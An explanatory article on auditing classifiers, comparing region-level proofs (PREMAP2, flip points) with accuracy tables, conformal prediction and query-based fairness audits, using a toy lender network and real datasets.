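Suppose the lender's filter passes anyone whose income and debt both lie within the range of past applicants. If no past applicant had a debt above 0.5, the filter blocks every wrongful approval but leaves half of all possible applicants without an automatic answer. If even one past applicant had a debt of 0.9, the filter passes all debts up to 0.9, and 64% of the wrongly approved area remains. An auditor can work this out easily because the filter's region is a box. If the filter is a neural network, its region may be as hard to describe as the classifier's.

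In a small test, Björklund and colleagues bounded the region of inputs that a network treats as familiar. They reused the two-input network from their comparison with inverse bound propagation. Kotha and colleagues had trained it, with an extra output for "unfamiliar", on two separate clusters of familiar points and on unfamiliar points scattered over the rest of a square. They had computed only an over-approximation of the familiar region, so they could prove only that the network rejects certain points. PREMAP2 took 6.9 seconds to add an under-approximation, which also proves that the network accepts certain points as familiar.

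Both proofs establish what the filter does, but an auditor must still judge whether that behavior is correct. For example, the set that provably passes could include a point far from both clusters, which would be a fault. When the filter has two inputs, an auditor can check for such faults by plotting the proved sets next to the training data. Nobody has produced comparable bounds for a filter that receives whole images.

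### Narrower questions

Acceptance regions, or useful bounds on them, seem hardest to obtain for large models. No existing method can bound the set of all pictures that an image classifier labels "stop sign". But an auditor can hold most of a picture fixed and bound the region over the remaining pixels, which may be enough to answer a practical question.

To model the sunbeam, Björklund and colleagues marked out a jagged triangle on one photograph of a stop sign. Their domain contains every version of the photograph in which the pixels inside the triangle are at least as bright as in the original, up to pure white. PREMAP2 then searched for parts of this domain where the network provably keeps its label. It proved nothing at first because the early bounds were too loose. The proved share of the region then rose towards the 90% target, more slowly as the remaining pieces became smaller. An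 accuracy-based audit could test a few hundred photographs of sunlit signs, but it could not cover every pattern of brightness in the triangle. However, the proof covers only one photograph and one triangle.

Most patterns in such a domain look like coloured static rather than a real sunbeam, so the share of patterns that keep the label is not the chance that the network will read a sunlit sign correctly. Giving realistic patterns more weight helps somewhat. In a test with a dark photograph, Björklund and colleagues reduced the weight of any patch with pixels brighter than the photograph's brightest pixel, since a sticker on the sign would usually be about as dark as its surroundings. They kept the bright patches in the domain because someone might use a reflector or lamp. With these weights, patches outside the traffic sign mattered even less than before.

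The same calculation can show which parts of a picture the network relies on. Björklund and colleagues moved a 4-by-4-pixel patch across a picture of a speed-limit sign and estimated, for each position, the share of all possible patch contents that keep the label. The share was slightly lower near the digit 5, which makes sense because other speed-limit signs differ only in that digit. Explanation methods often instead cover part of an image, for example with a grey square, and check whether the label changes, but the result can depend on the shade of grey.

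Björklund and colleagues then tested PREMAP2 on images where the right answer was known. Each image combined one traffic sign with three unrelated pictures, and the network was trained to name the sign, so a good explanation should highlight only the quarter containing the sign. PREMAP2 scored importance by the share of possible patches that would change the label. Over 20 images, every pixel it marked as important by this score was in the correct quarter. In about a fifth of the explanations, though, it found no patch that could change the label, so there was nothing to highlight. The researchers then also ranked the patches by how long PREMAP2 needed for each, on the theory that the network is more complicated in the parts of the image it relies on most. With this addition, the results were close to those of SHAP, the best of three standard explanation methods. SHAP took a couple of seconds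 at most, whereas PREMAP2 could take up to ten minutes for a single patch position. PREMAP2's advantage is that its main score, the share of patches that would change the label, has a clear meaning.

### The specification problem

An auditor needs some description of the intended region to call an accepted input a mistake. One objection is that anyone who could describe that region completely wouldn't need a classifier. The lender, for example, could run its rule, "income at least 0.25 above debt", as a program.

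A network can be useful even when a complete description exists. The aircraft networks imitate a large table of correct advice but take up much less memory. A person may also be able to judge any single picture but be too slow to do the classifier's job, and can still sort through a few hundred members of the region.

More often, people know some facts about the intended region without knowing all of it. Suppose an auditor has never seen the lender's rule, and so doesn't know the figure 0.25, but is sure that more debt never helps an application. The network refuses an applicant with income 0.1 and debt 0.6 but approves one with the same income and debt 0.9, so at least one of these decisions must be wrong. The auditor can find such a pair for every wrongly approved applicant with an income below 0.75, which covers two-thirds of the wrongly approved area. If the auditor instead knows that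 nobody who owes more than they earn should get a loan, they can identify seven-ninths of that area as wrongly approved.

The last two-ninths are applicants with high incomes and slightly lower debts. The auditor can't fault these approvals without knowing how far the lender wants income to exceed debt. An audit with a partial description can therefore prove that a region contains faults, but a clean result shows only that the region has none of the faults the description covers.

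Useful partial descriptions include rules of direction, such as the one about debt, and physical or logical limits, such as the fact that a customer who owes nothing can't fail to pay. Another is equal treatment, which requires that two applicants who differ only in race get the same answer. Rules like these don't specify what the answer should be, so they can't replace the classifier, but they apply to every possible input, including those without a true label.

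### Audits by nearest boundary point

Before tools like PREMAP existed, Yousefzadeh (2020), in *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries*, applied such rules by looking at one boundary point at a time. A "flip point" is an input to which a two-label network gives both labels equal scores. For a given person x, the method finds the nearest one by solving

minimise ‖x̂ − x‖ subject to z(x̂) = 1/2

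where x̂ is the flip point and z is the network's confidence in one of the two labels. The auditor can also allow only certain features to change, for example everything except education. In 2020 this took less than a second per person on a laptop.

For the lender's sound applicant, with income 0.9 and debt 0.3, the nearest flip point has a lower income and a higher debt, as expected. The hopeless applicant's nearest flip point has a lower debt, so this person would lose the loan by owing less. A reader can see from this that something is wrong.

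Yousefzadeh found a similar fault in a network that predicts whether credit card customers will fail to make their next payment. The network was right for 81.8% of test customers, slightly better than an earlier model for the same data. It predicted "default" for one customer, a 24-year-old woman with a current bill of $3,913. With her other data unchanged, the prediction would not switch to "non-default" until the bill fell to minus $2,310,000, so the network would predict default even if she owed nothing. The training data contained no customers with a bill of zero, so the network was never trained on this case.

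Another network predicted whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, with 86.08% accuracy. Yousefzadeh examined its treatment of a 25-year-old Black man who had left school after 11th grade and whom it had correctly placed in the lower group. Changing his race to Asian changed the network's confidence by at most 0.0007, which looks like equal treatment. But the flip points showed a difference when his education stayed fixed:

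| What may change | Race | Age at the flip point | Weekly hours at the flip point |
|---|---|---|---|
| education and other features | Black | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| education and other features | Asian | 29.9 | 42.3 |
| other features only | Black | 41.9 | 44.3 |
| other features only | Asian | 32.4 | 42.4 |

With his current schooling, he would have to be almost ten years older than an otherwise identical Asian man for the network to put him in the higher group. In all four cases he would also have to be married and work in technical support. A test that only swapped his race and checked the label would not have shown this.

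The method also works for groups. In the data, 99% of the women born in Mexico earned $50,000 or less, and the nearest flip point was male for 40% of these women. Fewer than 1% of the men born in Mexico had a female flip point.

Yousefzadeh also used flip points to repair a network. With 70% of young customers removed from the credit card training data, age became the third most influential feature in the network's decisions. Yousefzadeh then added flip points that differed from real customers in age, gave them the same labels as those customers, and retrained the network. Age fell to eleventh place, and accuracy rose from 80.83% to 80.9%.

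These audits are quick and easy to read, but they prove less than a bound does. The optimisation can return a flip point that isn't the nearest, although several optimisation programs almost always agreed on the answer. Which point is nearest also depends on how the auditor compares a year of age with an hour of work. A flip point is a single point near a single person, so a group audit covers only the people in the dataset. An auditor who examined the lender's past applicants, all with debts of at most 0.5, might well find only sensible flip points.

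### One table for both kinds of audit

Accuracy-based and region-level audits both fill in the same table, which sets the classifier's answer against the true label. For the lender it looks like this:

| | Test set: deserving | Test set: undeserving | Whole square: deserving | Whole square: undeserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40% | 2% | 28% | 28% |
| Refused | 0% | 58% | 0% | 44% |

The usual measures are all sums or ratios of the table's cells. Accuracy is the sum of "approved and deserving" and "refused and undeserving", which gives 98% on the test set and 72% on the whole square. Precision is "approved and deserving" divided by the total of the "approved" row, which gives 95% and 50%. On the square, that row's total is the region's volume, 56%. Both halves of the table use the same network and the same lender's rule, and differ only in the weight given to each applicant.

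*Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) proposes auditing such a table in conformal prediction, a technique that lets a classifier return a set of labels instead of just one. With two labels, the classifier can return either label, both, or neither. The developer uses calibration data (examples set aside for this purpose) to set a cut-off for each label so that the returned set contains the true label in, say, 90% of cases. This percentage, called the coverage, is the sum of four of the table's eight cells: the two in which the classifier returns only the correct label, and the two in which it returns both labels.

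Classifiers with the same coverage can behave differently. Suppose one gives each of 1,000 loan applicants one label and is wrong about 100. Another gives one label each to 900 of them, all correct, and returns no label for the other 100. Both have 90% coverage, but the second makes no wrong decisions and sends 100 people to a loan officer.

Zwart gives real figures for Tox21, a collection of laboratory tests for toxic effects of chemicals. For one of the tests, they add up to the following table of the classifier's answers on a separate audit sample:

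| Answer | Truly inactive | Truly active |
|---|---|---|
| "inactive" only | 58.1% | 1.1% |
| "active" only | 7.0% | 10.6% |
| both | 20.1% | 3.1% |

The coverage is 92%, slightly above the 90% requested. But 40% of the chemicals that the classifier calls "active" are inactive, while only 2% of those it calls "inactive" are active. A chemist who knew only the coverage would trust the two labels equally.

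The table also helps decide what to do with each answer. About one in 7.5 of the chemicals with both labels is active, so retesting them all makes sense if missing an active chemical costs more than about 7.5 times as much as a test.

The audit sample has to be separate from the calibration data, because the developer chose the cut-offs to suit that data. Coverage can also fall short when there is little calibration data. In Zwart's simulations with 100 calibration examples, the standard method missed its 90% target in 41% of runs. Zwart's correction was designed to miss the target in at most 10% of runs, and it missed in 9.6%.

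These figures hold only if future cases come from the same source as the audit sample, and Zwart describes drift from that source as the most serious practical limitation. The table also doesn't show which inputs are in each row. The lender's "approved" row combines sound applicants with hopeless ones, and the hopeless ones make up less than 5% of that row on the test set. A region-level audit examines the inputs within a single row, including those absent from the test set.

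### Fairness audits by query

For some questions, the auditor needs a number and has no use for the region. Statistical parity is a common fairness measure that compares how often two groups get a favourable label. The gap is the difference between two probability masses of the same acceptance region, one for each group's distribution:

gap = P(A_y | group a) − P(A_y | group b)

An auditor can estimate the difference in acceptance rates between groups by querying the classifier about random members of each group. Yan and Zhang note that an estimate within ε of the truth takes on the order of 1/ε² queries, which means hundreds for an error of 5 percentage points and tens of thousands for an error of 1 point.

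*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) describes an audit designed to stop earlier when the answer is clear. The auditor queries one person at a time, up to 4,000 people. After each answer, the auditor compares how well the results so far fit a gap above the permitted 5 points and a gap within it. The auditor stops and reports a violation when the first fits 16 times better, or compliance when the second fits about 5 times better. Pitsiorlas and colleagues don't claim that these thresholds guarantee a particular error rate here, because they come from a simpler kind of test.

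An audit of income predictors on two sets of census data compared men with women. When the true gap was about 17 points, the audit needed around 200 queries on average and was right in all 20 runs. With gaps of about 9 points, it needed around 2,400, and 25–30% of runs ended without a verdict. Using the network's raw scores instead of its decisions reduced the 2,400 to around 700, but the auditor then measures a gap in average scores, which isn't quite the same as a gap in decisions.

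Stopping the audit early saves little when the gap is close to the limit. This happened with equal opportunity, a stricter measure that compares only people who really have high incomes. For gaps of 7.5 and 8.2 points, the audit reached no verdict in 80% and 70% of runs, while a fixed sample of all 3,362 available people gave the right answer every time.

Björklund and colleagues used the acceptance region to assess statistical parity. They took two small networks that predict high income without using sex as an input, and modelled the distribution of the features separately for women and men. They then used PREMAP2 to bound the acceptance region and estimate its probability mass under each distribution. The smaller network, with three inputs and two hidden units, gave the favourable label to about 58% of women and 70% of men. This gap of 11 points is within their 15-point limit.

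For the larger network, with five inputs and 15 hidden units, the bounds were 51.1–53.2% for women and 66.9–68.5% for men. These bounds allow a gap of anywhere from 13.7 points (66.9 − 53.2) to 17.4 points, so they don't establish whether the network violates the limit, although Björklund and colleagues conclude that it always does. The range is still much narrower than that of ProbSpec, a competing program, whose bounds after ten minutes allowed a gap of 7.9 to 24.4 points. PREMAP2 took about 35 seconds, but its masses are estimates and varied by one to three points between runs.

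If only the gap matters, querying is the better choice. It works for a classifier of any size, needs no weights, and uses real people instead of a model of the population. But the gap doesn't measure whether the right people in each group get the favourable label. The lender's network could approve men and women at the same rate and still give loans to everyone with a debt above 0.75. The auditor would also have to repeat the queries if the population changed, but could reuse a bounded region with a new distribution.

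A company that changes its model after the audit can defeat either approach. Proofs about a region apply only to the weights the auditor analysed. Yan and Zhang propose a partial defence for audits by query. If the auditor knows which family of models the company uses, they can choose queries so that all models in the family consistent with the answers have nearly the same gap. The company can then switch to another model in the family, but it can't change the gap much without contradicting an earlier answer. The best algorithm for choosing such queries is too slow to run, so Yan and Zhang give a practical one that needs only moderately more queries.

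### How often errors occur

The shape and volume of a region don't show how often a classifier will make mistakes in use. A second lender's network might approve anyone whose income exceeds their debt by 0.2 instead of 0.25. The wrongly approved strip covers about 4% of the square, compared with 28% for the first lender. But many people borrow as much as they think a lender will allow, so perhaps 30% of the second lender's applicants fall in that strip, while the first lender wrongly approves 2% of its test applicants. Someone who compared the two networks by the volume of their faults would choose the second, which makes mistakes 15 times as often.

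A test set drawn from recent applicants would show this immediately. It also has an advantage when nobody can specify the intended region, because its labels can come from actual outcomes. If people in a certain trade often fail to repay, loan records will contain these failures even if no auditor thought to look for them.

European law currently emphasizes measured performance. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and resilient to errors and faults, and their instructions must state the accuracy measures, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. These duties apply to uses such as credit assessment from 2 December 2027, after a postponement reported by the National Law Review, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page.
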